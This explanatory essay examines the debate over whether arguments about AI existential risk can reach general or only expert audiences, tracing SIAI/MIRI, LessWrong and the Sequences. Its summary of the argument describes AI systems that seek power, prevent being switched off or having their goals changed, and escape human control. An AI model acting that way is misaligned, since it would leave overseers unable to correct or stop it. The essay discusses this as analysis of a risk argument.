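# Who can follow arguments about AI existential risk? The debate over expert and general audiences

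## The claim and the four questions inside it

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since the early 2000s, people who take the possibility seriously have disagreed about whom to tell. According to the narrow-audience view, the realistic audience is a small set of highly intelligent, technically minded readers. Its opponents answer that ordinary people follow the argument well enough, or that many more people could learn to follow it with training in reasoning.

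Three organisations recur in the dispute. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) opened in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI says its work helped found the field of AI alignment, which studies how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. LessWrong (LW), a forum on reasoning and AI, opened in 2009. *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, by one of its members, addressed readers who believed that the forum made people more rational so that they would see why AI risk matters. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) has run workshops in reasoning since 2012.

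One of the plainest statements of the narrow-audience view comes from an essay that opposes it. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published in 2022 by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes people who think the argument is so sophisticated that only an intellectual elite can appreciate it. They reason that if professors on Twitter are hard to convince, the public and foreign governments must be out of reach. This assumes that whatever keeps the professors from being convinced affects everyone else at least as strongly. The essay offers the opposite guess, that the sceptics who won't change their minds cluster in intellectual circles close to the AI risk community, and that people with less intellectual status at stake agree more readily.

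### What a reader has to follow

MIRI's *The Problem* gives a short version of the argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a longer one in six premises, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Without their vocabulary, the two come to roughly this:

1. Machines can become far more capable than people at science, strategy, persuasion and other work that brings power.
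2. Companies will build such machines to pursue goals over long periods, because machines like that are useful.
3. Nobody knows how to make sure that the goals are the intended ones.
4. Almost any long-range goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach if someone switches the machine off or changes its goal. A capable machine's plans will therefore tend to include gaining power and preventing interference.
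5. People will fail to stop machines that are more capable than they are.
6. The result is extinction, or a future that humans permanently no longer control.

The claim about capability is easy to follow. MIRI's evidence for it includes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and could beat any human player after three days. It is much harder to judge whether, and how soon, AI will also outperform people in science or politics, and specialists disagree about this too.

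The claim about goals has drawn an objection that any patient reader can follow. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 post, Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as an example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides what to do with it. Karnofsky called this a tool, whereas an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself. He thought very capable AI could run as a tool, and that SIAI had simply assumed an agent. MIRI holds that solving problems over long periods is essentially the same as goal-directed behaviour, and adds that the leading companies are now deliberately trying to build systems that behave this way. The second point addresses what companies will do but leaves open whether they had to build AI this way.

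Technical knowledge matters most for the claim that nobody can reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend. Engineers create a modern AI system by running a training procedure that adjusts a very large network of numbers until its outputs score well. They do not write its goals into it, and they cannot tell from the finished network what it will pursue in new situations. MIRI separates two difficulties: choosing the right goal (outer alignment) and getting any chosen goal into the system at all (inner alignment). It illustrates the second with an analogy to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food that served them well until they invented junk food. Everybody can follow the analogy, but judging whether training resembles evolution in the relevant respect takes a good deal of machine learning knowledge.

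Philosophers and AI researchers call the claim about power *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals make the same intermediate aims useful. Its weak form, that power helps with many goals, sounds like common sense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a much stronger form, that machines would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. A reader who accepts the weak form may not notice that the argument has shifted to the strong one.

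Expertise in AI does not guarantee familiarity with this step either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. He found that 63% of them, and 70% of the academics, had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Only about one in ten of the people contacted replied, and a person can know the idea without knowing the term. Still, a technical audience plainly includes people who have not met the argument.

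The last two steps have little to do with computer science. AI Impacts listed ten arguments for AI existential risk and polled readers on them. It notes in the list that there are many forms of power and that greater competence may not outweigh the others. It also asks why the same reasoning does not make corporations an existential risk. A historian or a diplomat may judge such questions better than an engineer. Whether losing control would be a catastrophe also depends partly on what one values.

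### Four claims that come apart

Somebody who thinks it pointless to tell most people about all this may have any of four claims in mind:

- comprehension: few people can understand the argument;
- persuasion: the argument will move few people;
- leverage: few people can affect the outcome;
- harm: telling everyone else does damage.

The answer to any one of the four questions can be yes while the answers to the other three are no. Karnofsky, for example, understood SIAI's argument but was not persuaded by it. He set it out in six steps of his own and rejected it. SIAI supporters had attributed objections like his to a layman's misunderstandings, and for a long time he suspected that they were right and gave his own opinion little weight. After many conversations, some with people outside SIAI who he believed knew the subject well, he concluded that the objections stood. Luke Muehlhauser,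 then SIAI's executive director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or ones that SIAI had not answered in clear writing. So disagreement is poor evidence of misunderstanding. Carlsmith and MIRI's research leaders certainly understand the argument, but their estimates are far apart. Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in. The conditions differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

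*The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, draws similar distinctions. It treats the subject as hard to bring up, believe, understand and act on, each for its own reasons. The obstacles to belief it lists include the failure of every past prediction of the end of the world and people's reluctance to think about their own death, neither of which has much to do with intelligence. To show how slowly people respond even to visible danger, it cites survivors of the attacks of 11 September 2001, who waited six minutes on average before leaving the towers. This is a campaigner's collection of general psychology, and nobody measured those effects on audiences for AI risk, but it gives plausible reasons why people who follow every step of the argument may still be indifferent.

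People can also agree with an argument without following much of it. AI Impacts' essay describes a make-up artist who ranted at length about the dangers of advanced AI and a driver in Santiago who excitedly agreed. These are anecdotes, and the speakers may have been thinking of a film. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, one speaker argues that an audience told to "pause AI" still gets the main point, that AI is dangerous and a feasible remedy exists. The other replies that some listeners will think the slogan also covers harmless, useful systems.

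Which audience has leverage depends on the goal. AI Impacts guesses that convincing the ten most relevant heads of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, but admits to having little evidence for this. If that is right, and nobody else can influence those ten, wider public understanding makes no difference. But in the same essay, AI Impacts points out that obstructing a technology takes far less knowledge than building it. Public dislike has seriously held back genetic engineering, and the people who dislike it don't need to know how it works. The narrow-audience view therefore suits a plan to solve alignment, which needs a few gifted researchers, better than a plan to slow AI down, which almost anybody can help with.

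The claim about harm was an early source of conflict on LessWrong. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a post by a graduate student in mathematics, argued that listeners who don't find a speaker credible become less willing to think about existential risk. Its author had in mind clever people met in graduate school, the audience that the narrow-audience view selects. (In 2014 the author added that the post had rested on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of SIAI.) Harm can also follow when the message succeeds with people who understand the argument, are moved by it and have leverage. AI Impacts observes that many people from the AI safety community have gone on to build more capable AI, and some of them run the organisations that do it.

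### Understanding and deference

Someone who understands the argument can say which step they would give up and what would change if they did. Deference means accepting the conclusion because trusted people hold it. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Ilya Sutskever and many other AI researchers signed a statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is one sentence long and gives no reasons, so any persuasive force it has comes from who signed it.

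In democratic politics, people usually defer to others, mainly because they have so little time. Voters need some opinion on taxes, hospitals, energy and war, but months of study on any one of these would hardly change the result of an election with millions of votes. They therefore take cues from parties, newspapers, professional bodies and friends. Legislators vote on far more subjects than they could master, so they rely on advisers and committees. Few supporters of a limit on some pollutant could explain the toxicology behind it. The comprehension claim could therefore be entirely true and still matter little for policy, if the public trusts people who do understand.

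Listeners who cannot check the steps of an argument have to judge experts by their credibility, so a speaker's manner and reputation count for a great deal. AI Impacts includes expert opinion among its ten arguments. The median member of several expert groups puts the probability of human extinction or a similar loss of power at roughly 0.4% to 5%. AI Impacts also gives the counterargument that none of these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. Individual experts' estimates vary much more. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who puts it at effectively zero.

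Deference is common inside the narrow audience too. *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a LessWrong post revised in January 2011, asked whether readers were just supposed to believe Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI's best-known researcher, and suggested that a few years of study might help. A hostile commenter on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* complained that many members could not follow the mathematics or the reasoning and trusted Yudkowsky's conclusions anyway. LessWrong users call the gap between what a listener already accepts and an argument's conclusion *inferential distance*. Trust is one way for a listener to reach the conclusion without following the steps in between.

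### What an audience is worth

A small calculation shows how the claims interact. Suppose an audience's value is its size × the share who understand × the share of those people who then act × the effect of each person who acts. The numbers in the table and the unit of value are invented.

| | Size | Understand | Of those, act | Effect each | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist essay | 10,000 | 20% | 5% | 100 | 10,000 |
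| Popular video | 5,000,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 1 | 500 |
| Same video, more action | 5,000,000 | 10% | 2% | 1 | 10,000 |

The essay leads 100 people to act, each with a large effect, while the video leads 500 to act, each with a small one. The essay's total effect is twenty times the video's. If 2% of the viewers who understand the video act on it, the totals are equal, although the share who understand has not changed. Viewers who don't understand the video may also act out of deference. They number 4,500,000 of its 5,000,000 viewers, and if one in a thousand of them acts on trust, that adds 4,500 units of effect to the video's original 500.

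Harm can reverse the ranking. Suppose 3% of the viewers who understand the video act on it, so that it is worth 15,000 units and beats the essay. If 1% of all viewers, 50,000 people, come away hostile and each subtracts 0.2 units, the video loses 10,000 units and falls to 5,000, behind the essay. The essay can also do harm. If a single reader responds by founding a company that speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems, and this subtracts 6,000 units, the essay falls to 4,000 and the video leads again.

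Multiplication is too simple because it gives every additional person the same effect, whereas a political campaign may achieve almost nothing until it has a majority and a great deal afterwards. The audiences also affect each other, since a minister is more likely to take a specialist's advice if voters already care about the subject.

Funders have actually tried this kind of calculation. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch multiplied the minutes viewers spent on each channel by three weights: the quality of the audience, how well the message comes across, and how closely it matches what the funder wants said. The last weight can go as low as −1 to allow for harm. They estimated that good channels deliver 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. One creator of short videos, whom they had credited with 18, replied with corrected viewing and cost figures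 that gave 389. Such corrections can settle how many people watched and what the videos cost, but not how to weight the audience. Chen and Abramovitch set that weight at 1 for a randomly chosen human being, expect most values to lie between 0.1 and 100, and allow perhaps a billion for an audience consisting only of the President of the United States. Anyone who chooses weights near the top of that scale has already assumed the leverage claim.

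## 2000 to 2009: writing to train the readers the argument needed

SIAI opened in July 2000 to build a machine more intelligent than people, and to build it quickly. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had argued that nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, and that the best hope of getting ahead of it was to build a self-improving AI by 2010, preferably by 2005. AI was still the remedy in this plan, so the people who mattered were those who could build it or pay for it.

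The plan was to recruit founders, funders, writers and "genius-level programmers" first. Yudkowsky estimated that an article needed at least 1,000 readers to produce one useful helper, and that readers already comfortable with radical ideas about technology would be about ten times as likely to become one. He therefore aimed at Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, and at science fiction magazines. He did not count on small donors, because even charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80% of their money from a few large ones.

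The plan treats the rest of the population mostly as a source of trouble. Yudkowsky expected many people to react badly, some from moral principle and some from reflexes picked up from *Star Trek*, and he feared that politicians would then interfere. He thought the project would be easiest if only a minority of technology enthusiasts heard about it or believed in it. He doubted that this could last, since somebody else would spread the idea, and the plan's final stage includes work to accustom the public to it. But he considered how to program the final AI an engineering question, and he would not have put it even to a worldwide vote.

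These arguments are about leverage and harm, and they would hold even if every newspaper reader could follow the case for AI. *SIAI critique*, by an early opponent who favoured regulation, complains of SIAI's "contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the general public". The plan supports the charge of contempt for the democratic process better than the charge of contempt for the public, because it keeps the decision from SIAI's own board of directors as well as from voters, in both cases because they might meddle.

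By 2001 SIAI was also working on how to give such a machine goals that would be good for people, which required rarer abilities. An AI that rewrites itself has to trust its own reasoning, and a result in mathematical logic, Löb's theorem, limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Yudkowsky was still working on this problem in 2011, when he told an interviewer that he felt his mathematics was inadequate for it. He said a colleague had once proved in 30 seconds a result that he had failed to prove in an hour. He wanted the most able people either to join a cautious project or to stay out of AI, because a careless project has an easier job and might finish first.

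Such a high bar deterred some of the people SIAI wanted to recruit. In December 2009 SIAI's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* reported that brilliant, capable people had held back from getting in touch because they doubted that they were good enough. By then the work on offer had broadened to include planning a popular book and making videos about AI risk for "key groups".

### Why the essays began

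In 2006 Yudkowsky started the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning. In the 2011 interview he said that he had spent a few years failing to get other people involved, and had concluded that he must "go back to the beginning, start over, and explain all the basics". His example was an imaginary charity for cute kittens with rare diseases. He said AI research could not compete with it until donors understood that their feelings barely respond to the size of a problem, that a cause can be appealing without being important, and that extra money does less good where plenty of people already give.

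LessWrong's account of its own history emphasizes the need for researchers. According to the passage quoted in *Book Review*, a 2023 LessWrong post about David McRaney's *How Minds Change*, Yudkowsky had made less progress on AI safety research than he wanted, so he turned to teaching the reasoning skills it required, to build a community where he could find and train researchers. The essays were meant to serve both donors, who only have to compare causes, and researchers, who have to make progress on a problem where nobody can yet check the answer.

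Yudkowsky thought the subject was unusually easy to get wrong, for experts and general readers alike. People make mistakes about AI, morality, very powerful beings and ideal societies, and they are prone to make all of these mistakes at once when they discuss how to give an AI good goals. He estimated that teaching people to avoid the usual mistakes took two years of writing and at least a month of reading.

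A hypothetical example shows the appeal of training readers. If an argument has ten unfamiliar steps and 80% of readers get through each, only 11% reach the end. Explaining one step perfectly raises this to 13%, while training that lifts every step to 95% raises it to 60%. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, which isn't quite true. By the same multiplication, a reader who follows every step but gives each a 95% chance of being true should be only 60% confident that the whole argument holds.

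Yudkowsky said SIAI grew faster and attracted more interesting people once he began writing the essays. He gave no figures. SIAI would also have grown if the essays had only attracted people who already reasoned as he did, so its growth doesn't show that the essays trained readers.

### Inferential distance

One of the essays, Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), deals with why explanations fail. It starts with hunter-gatherers, who lived in bands of at most 200 people and had no writing. Everyone in a band had the same background knowledge. Someone who found an oasis had to tell the others where it was, but did not have to explain what an oasis is or why water is good to drink. An explanation needed at most one new idea. If someone said something with no obvious support, the others could safely conclude that the speaker was a liar or an idiot, because nobody had a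 body of knowledge that the others had never heard of.

According to the essay, people still expect this, although science now produces conclusions a hundred steps away from common knowledge. When a listener doesn't believe a claim, the speaker goes back one step in the argument, even though the listener is missing two or more. The listener then hears another unsupported claim from a visibly annoyed speaker and decides that the speaker is crazy, while the speaker decides that the listener is stupid.

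Yudkowsky complained of three misunderstandings in the 2011 interview, and they illustrate the problem. A woman might hear that a very intelligent AI could destroy humanity while pursuing some trivial goal.

1. She thinks of intelligence as book learning, and answers that it is no match for a gun. She lacks the premise that intelligence includes whatever allowed people to invent guns, and the social skills that persuade others to fire them.
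2. When the speaker has explained this, she asks why AIs would hate us. She pictures them as a foreign tribe, and lacks the premise that possible minds vary enormously, with all human minds in one small corner.
3. When the speaker has explained this too, she says that such a clever machine would surely notice that its goal was pointless. She lacks the premise that an AI does not look over its program and decide whether to obey, because the program is what does the deciding.

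A speaker who gave up after the first answer would have left two gaps open and might have blamed the listener's intelligence. None of the three premises is hard to state. LessWrong's glossary entry *Inferential Distance* makes the same point with evolution. A physicist who had never heard of the theory would quickly grasp the evidence for it, but a person with no scientific background would first need to learn what counts as evidence and why some kinds are better than others. The distance depends on what the listener already knows, so learning more can shorten it.

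The hunter-gatherer story is speculation, and the essay cites no experiment for it. The practical advice doesn't depend on it: begin with what the audience accepts, and never show more confidence in an argument than the audience can yet see a reason for. (In 2010 LessWrong members quarrelled over whether Yudkowsky's own manner was costing SIAI its credibility.)

A more serious weakness is that people can use the idea to dismiss any disagreement as a failure to understand. The woman in the example might fully understand the third premise and still doubt that a real AI would have one fixed goal. Explaining the basics further would not answer that objection. SIAI's supporters made the mistake of treating Karnofsky's objections as misunderstandings. A speaker can guard against this by asking the listener to restate the argument and say which step fails.

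### Claims that sound absurd

Some listeners stop listening before they hear any reasons. They use the *absurdity heuristic*, the mental shortcut of treating a claim's strangeness as evidence that it is false. They compare the claim with familiar things, and the closest match for an AI that destroys humanity is a film. Films are made up, so the claim feels silly. SIAI ran into this problem early. Its long 2001 design document has one section on film clichés about AI and another that rejects the idea of AIs rebelling like an oppressed people.

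Dismissing claims that sound outlandish is usually a good shortcut, since most of them are false and nobody has time to check them all. It is least reliable for things that nobody has experienced. Yudkowsky observed, for instance, that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and argued that physics allows a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so such a mind would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds. That sounds like fantasy, but it follows from the speed by simple division. But the calculation covers only hardware, and Yudkowsky thought that software probably mattered much more. The shortcut would also have given the right answer in 1999 to anyone who used it to dismiss the prospect of a self-improving AI by 2005 or 2010.

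People who do listen can still misjudge what they hear. In a 2008 book chapter on global risks, Yudkowsky described errors that psychologists had documented in experiments. The table lists most of them and how each might affect a judgement about AI.

| Error | What people do | Possible effect on a judgement of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Judge likelihood by how easily examples come to mind | Nobody remembers an extinction, so the risk seems low |
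| Hindsight bias | See past events as more predictable than they were | They expect clear warning of the next disaster |
| Conjunction fallacy | Find a detailed story likelier than a vague one | A vivid takeover story convinces too easily |
| Confirmation bias | Look for evidence that supports their view | Believers and sceptics both grow more certain |
| Anchoring | Stay close to the first number they hear | Their estimate depends on whom they heard first |
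| Affect heuristic | Let liking or dislike settle the facts | Fans of a technology underrate its dangers |
| Scope neglect | Barely respond to the number of lives at stake | Extinction feels little worse than a large accident |
| Overconfidence | Give ranges and probabilities that are too sure | They call an outcome impossible without good grounds |
| Bystander apathy | Leave action to others when many are present | They assume that somebody is dealing with it |

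To illustrate scope neglect, Yudkowsky often cited a study that asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In another study, residents of four American states would pay only 22% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in those states than to protect one. If people's concern depends so little on numbers, telling them that billions will die may not worry them much more than telling them that thousands will.

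However, the errors on the list can mislead people on both sides of the argument about AI. Each detail added to a story about an AI takeover makes the story more gripping but less probable. Confirmation bias can affect people who are convinced of the risk as much as those who doubt it. So a course on these errors might make students better judges of AI risk without making them more worried about it.

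### Teaching skills and leaving the belief alone

Yudkowsky's *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, published in March 2009, applies this approach to society as a whole. Its example is religion, which Yudkowsky takes to be false. He compares religion to a dead canary in a coal mine, because removing the bird does not remove the gas. If all religion vanished tomorrow, he argues, the habits of thought that made it possible would remain and produce other errors.

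He therefore proposes a thought experiment. A teacher may teach any generally useful method of reasoning but may not mention religion, even by a hint. Five years later, somebody surveys the students and a control group to see how many in each have lost their faith. If the students have lost it at a higher rate, the course has raised the "waterline" above religion. He doesn't oppose direct attacks on religion, and he gives priority to fighting its immediate harms. But he holds that defeating religion would leave most of the work undone.

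The same strategy suits AI risk. A teacher who argues for the conclusion has to persuade each new listener on each new topic, while a student who has learned to reason well should be able to assess the argument without help. The strategy assumes that one set of skills prevents many different errors and that people use those skills outside the classroom. CFAR later built its workshops around that hope.

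The essay does not claim that only clever people can learn this. Yudkowsky thought nearly all the material would fit into a single undergraduate course with no prerequisites. He also thought some of the cleverest people alive had never learned it, and cited two Nobel laureates who were religious, the chemist Richard Smalley and the economist Robert Aumann. In 2011 he distinguished intelligence, sound method and deep understanding of the problem, and feared that someone could have a good deal of all three and still build a disastrous AI. On this view, a brilliant researcher may need the training more than an ordinary person does, because the researcher can do more damage.

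Aumann is an awkward example, though, because he is famous for a theorem about how ideally rational people with shared starting assumptions must come to agree, so he almost certainly knew the basics of probability. Either he did not apply them to religion, and a course may not be enough, or he did apply them and disagreed with Yudkowsky about the result. The experiment also depends on a belief that everyone running it already knows to be false, and there is no agreed answer on AI risk against which to mark the students.

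The essays reached a very unusual readership. *Book Review* cites LessWrong surveys in which the average reported IQ was 138, though it says the true figure may be 10 to 15 points lower. It concludes that the community grew by selection, because dense writing attracted curious, clever people who tolerated odd ideas and put off everyone else. The survey figures show that a programme open in principle to anybody ended up with much the same audience as the 1999 recruiting plan, but they don't measure how much those readers learned.

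### Too long to tell a friend

The length of the Sequences was also an obstacle. A LessWrong member later objected that they run to about 1,700 pages, of which perhaps ten hold the core idea, and that people who have read them can only tell their friends to read them too. In 45 to 60 minutes of conversation, he had convinced his father, a religious man of 60 with no technical training, that AI was a serious danger, without needing to change his father's religion first. This is one anecdote, and a father may be inclined to trust his son, but it counts against the idea that everyone needs to read all of the Sequences.

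One participant in that discussion replied that no short version exists, and that competent people have not tried to write one because they can see that they don't know how. The father's case seems to contradict this, but he only accepted the conclusion, and nobody checked whether he could have defended it against a good counterargument. The objector himself granted that understanding the problem well enough to solve it is different from understanding it well enough to support people who might.

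Yudkowsky looked for other formats. According to notes on SIAI's plans published by Open Philanthropy (2011), he was turning the Sequences into "readable, marketable books". The outline he described that year had 27 chapters of 5,000 to 10,000 words each, so the result would still have been long, at least 135,000 words. He also wrote fiction. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he told the journalist Horgan that he did so because nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience. He said that diagrams can explain a proof of Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, but that readers need a story to feel what using it is like.

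Single ideas from the essays also spread more easily than the essays as a whole. One reader of *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* commented that its idea might be the one he most often tried to explain to others, though the essay warns that nobody can explain it in just a few words.

The strongest defence of the Sequences' length is that they were a course for future researchers, who would not need to pass them on to anyone. Another member of the same discussion judged them a failure by that standard. He wrote that one of their main goals had been to find people who could do Yudkowsky's work in his place, and he did not think they had produced any.

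## 2010 to 2012: whether it mattered if most listeners were put off

Yudkowsky's writing drew some readers in and put others off, and in August 2010 SIAI's supporters began to argue about whether it mattered that some were put off. The argument started with *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, which a graduate student had posted under the name multifoliaterose. He thought that advocates who lack credibility raise the risk they are warning about, even if everything they say is true.

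To explain how this happens, multifoliaterose borrowed a comparison from another LessWrong writer. People keep something like a running score for every idea, adding or subtracting points for whatever they associate with it. When a speaker says something hard to believe, listeners take points off the speaker. If they know the speaker campaigns about existential risk, they take points off that subject too, and more if the claim sounds like a bid for status. Other people then avoid the subject so that nobody will associate them with it.

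multifoliaterose's example was a remark by Yudkowsky about what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Michael Vassar, then SIAI's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague would have the job of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one turned up. Listeners easily hear this as a claim that Yudkowsky's work matters more than almost anybody else's, which they could not check even if it were true. multifoliaterose concluded that donating to SIAI probably did harm, and he advised donors who agreed to withhold their money until its staff took more care. Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at SIAI, granted that it had done some damage to the subject but thought its overall effect was good. In a 2014 note, multifoliaterose partly changed his mind. He still called his concerns legitimate, but he thought they had mattered less than he supposed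 in 2010, and he said his criticisms did not apply to MIRI as it then was.

The evidence on both sides was anecdotal. multifoliaterose relied on acquaintances at graduate school who did not believe Yudkowsky. One commenter had hardly ever seen anybody react badly to Yudkowsky, and attributed the ridicule to the subject and to his lack of a doctorate, neither of which a more modest tone would change. Another commenter knew several very clever people who read his work on AI as entertainment. The video with the meteorite remark had only about 500 views, probably mostly from sympathisers. multifoliaterose replied that he had picked it as a clear example of something Yudkowsky did more mildly elsewhere.

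Nobody counted the people who tried LessWrong and left. In the discussion under *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, a commenter wanted to hear from people who had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, looked around and never come back, but he doubted that anybody could even estimate their number. Members could see only the newcomers who stayed, so any impression they had of how the writing was received was bound to be too favourable.

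### Tone and honesty

multifoliaterose soon put off part of his own audience. In October 2010, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, he listed eight mistakes he had made in this post and three that followed it. He had begun during SIAI's annual conference, when its staff were too busy to answer, and some supporters took this for an ambush. He had criticised without praising, had made it personal, and had shown nobody at SIAI a draft, which would have corrected several misconceptions. He had also announced that he gave Yudkowsky's project very little chance of success before he explained why. As a result, some of the people he most wanted to influence stopped taking him seriously.

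These people regularly read a forum about reasoning well. If they too judged an argument partly by the manner of the person making it, then whether someone is put off by that manner is a poor test of whether they can reason.

Some members thought that a more cautious SIAI would lose more than it gained. One had watched Yudkowsky's online debates expecting him to dodge the awkward questions, and had been impressed when he answered them directly and still sounded reasonable. Vladimir Nesov, another member, argued that changing one's apparent level of confidence is equivalent to lying. multifoliaterose answered that speakers can sound less sure without lying, at least at first, by giving their reasons before their conclusion. Yudkowsky had given nearly the same advice in his 2007 essay on inferential distance, so the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to.

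The order of presentation doesn't help when somebody asks a direct question. One commenter wondered what Yudkowsky should say if a potential donor asked whether SIAI's work was worth more than everybody else's. multifoliaterose thought SIAI could honestly avoid making that claim, because the best place for the next donation need not be where people do the most valuable work. He believed that some politicians had a higher expected value to humanity than all existential risk researchers combined, but that work on existential risk had the most room for more money.

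### The top 5%

multifoliaterose had written to Vassar about all this before he posted. As he understood the reply, Vassar held that the people whom such remarks dissuade are too irrational for it to be worthwhile for them to think about existential risk at all. This is a second-hand report. multifoliaterose said that he might have misunderstood, and he invited Vassar to clarify his position in public.

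Others gave their own defenses of the reported position. One commenter found it reasonable because the people who needed to understand the danger were those likely to work on AI or fund it. Another member, writing about criticism of LessWrong in 2011, said he might decide to ignore the beliefs of anyone who condemned him without looking at what he did. He called this coherent, though perhaps not wise.

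The best-known defence was a comment whose writer preferred "a few really good rationalists as allies" to many mediocre ones who think "oh, cool" and do nothing. People who replied took the writer to be Yudkowsky. The writer asked readers to think of him as concerned with the top 5% rather than the average case, but he still cared how fast the ideas spread, because a larger audience has more people in its top 5%. This view is milder than the one attributed to Vassar, since it gives a reason to want a large audience.

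The preference makes sense if people's contributions are very unequal. The table uses invented numbers for an audience of 10,000, in which the top 5% of contributors are 500 people. It shows the share of the audience's total contribution that is lost when some members leave.

| Who walks away | If each top member contributes twice as much as anyone else | If each contributes 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
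| 7,600 of the other 9,500 | 72% | 13% |
| 100 of the top 500 | 2% | 17% |

If one of the best people matters as much as 100 ordinary listeners, losing a fifth of the best people is worse than losing four fifths of everybody else. A blunt style that drives away 7,600 ordinary listeners makes up for the loss if it brings in 76 more of the best. If the ratio is 2 to 1, it would have to bring in 3,800, more than seven times the number of such people in the original audience.

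Donations tend to be very unequal, as Yudkowsky noted in 1999 when he decided not to count on small donors. Contributions to research may be just as unequal, but that doesn't mean anyone can identify the best researchers in advance. One commenter thought Yudkowsky might be the most likely person to solve the problem of safe AI, but still objected to how much everyone relied on him. The commenter pointed out that Einstein may once have been the best candidate to find a unified theory of physics, and he never found one.

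The calculation also rests on the assumption that a manner that repels average listeners doesn't repel the best ones. multifoliaterose was fairly certain that SIAI's statements were driving away the people it most needed. The first commenter on his post had the same impression and was himself a likely recruit. He liked unconventional views and distrusted academic respectability, and Yudkowsky and others had convinced him that technological risks deserved far more attention. But he kept finding things on LessWrong that struck him as signs of a crank, and he thought they were alienating large numbers of good readers.

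### Openness and intelligence

Whether someone will hear out a strange claim depends on temperament as well as ability. One commenter had come to existential risk through Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. They convinced him that Yudkowsky knew how to think, so the odder claims didn't bother him. He wondered whether he had an unusual personality. multifoliaterose guessed that he did, and said the same was true of himself. He said most of the equally clever people he had met were much less open. He also thought that someone who dismisses Yudkowsky too quickly is being irrational about that one thing, and might still make a useful researcher.

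Talking to strangers about seeing the planet through to safety may select for the wrong trait. If only one in ten of the best mathematicians will listen to such talk, a group that recruits this way loses nine tenths of them. Those who remain are unusually ready to accept strange ideas, some of which are wrong. A young field needs people who will find its mistakes, and many of them may be among those put off. On the other hand, hardly anyone respectable was working on the problem in 2010, so people who couldn't bear to seem odd would probably not have stayed long.

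Clever people may even be harder to recruit than others. Another commenter observed that people who discover existential risk on their own get to feel clever, whereas people who hear of it from a friend have to admit that they missed it. He guessed that this is worse for smart people who believe they already have most things figured out.

### Donors, politicians and voters

The most direct challenge to the wider argument about public relations came from a newcomer, who asked why it mattered at all whether laymen were aware of the problem. Ordinary people can respond to global warming by using less energy or voting differently, the newcomer reasoned, but dangerous AI seemed to be a problem for a small group of computer scientists and cognitive scientists.

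Somebody answered by listing the government agencies that pay for research, the legislators and officials with influence over them, technology companies and their investors, political and military leaders, and bright young people choosing careers. Few of them would ever do technical work on the problem, but many could decide whether others did it and under what rules.

The newcomer had also considered fundraising. Someone who thinks SIAI is mad gives nothing, but neither does someone who has never heard of it, so SIAI could gain money from statements that make a few people enthusiastic and many scornful. This works as long as scornful people do nothing worse than decline to give, and multifoliaterose's point was that they can also make the subject disreputable for others. *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?* describes a scenario in which a famous person portrays LessWrong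 as a cult that believes in a heaven and a hell, frightens people into giving money, and places itself above the experts. Well-read members would find most of this wrong, but the attack would be aimed at other people.

People also disagreed about whether money from poor reasoners was worth having. One member replied to the comment about the top 5% by asking how much of SIAI's income already came from people the commenter would call mediocre. Another thought it absurd to dismiss people with resources because they were irrational. He argued that another hundred million dollars spent on existential risk would make the world safer, even if much of it went to the less likely dangers.

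Politicians were a harder case, because they would make decisions whether or not they could reason well. One member remarked that few people in the US Congress were good rationalists but that their opinions mattered anyway. Another replied that he expected to have little effect on them. He noted that Congress had once condemned prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, as "terror markets", and said that sensible policy on existential risk would be far better than its usual performance. But he thought the subject's strangeness helped in one way, because neither party had a position on it yet and it might be possible to get something done without taking a side.

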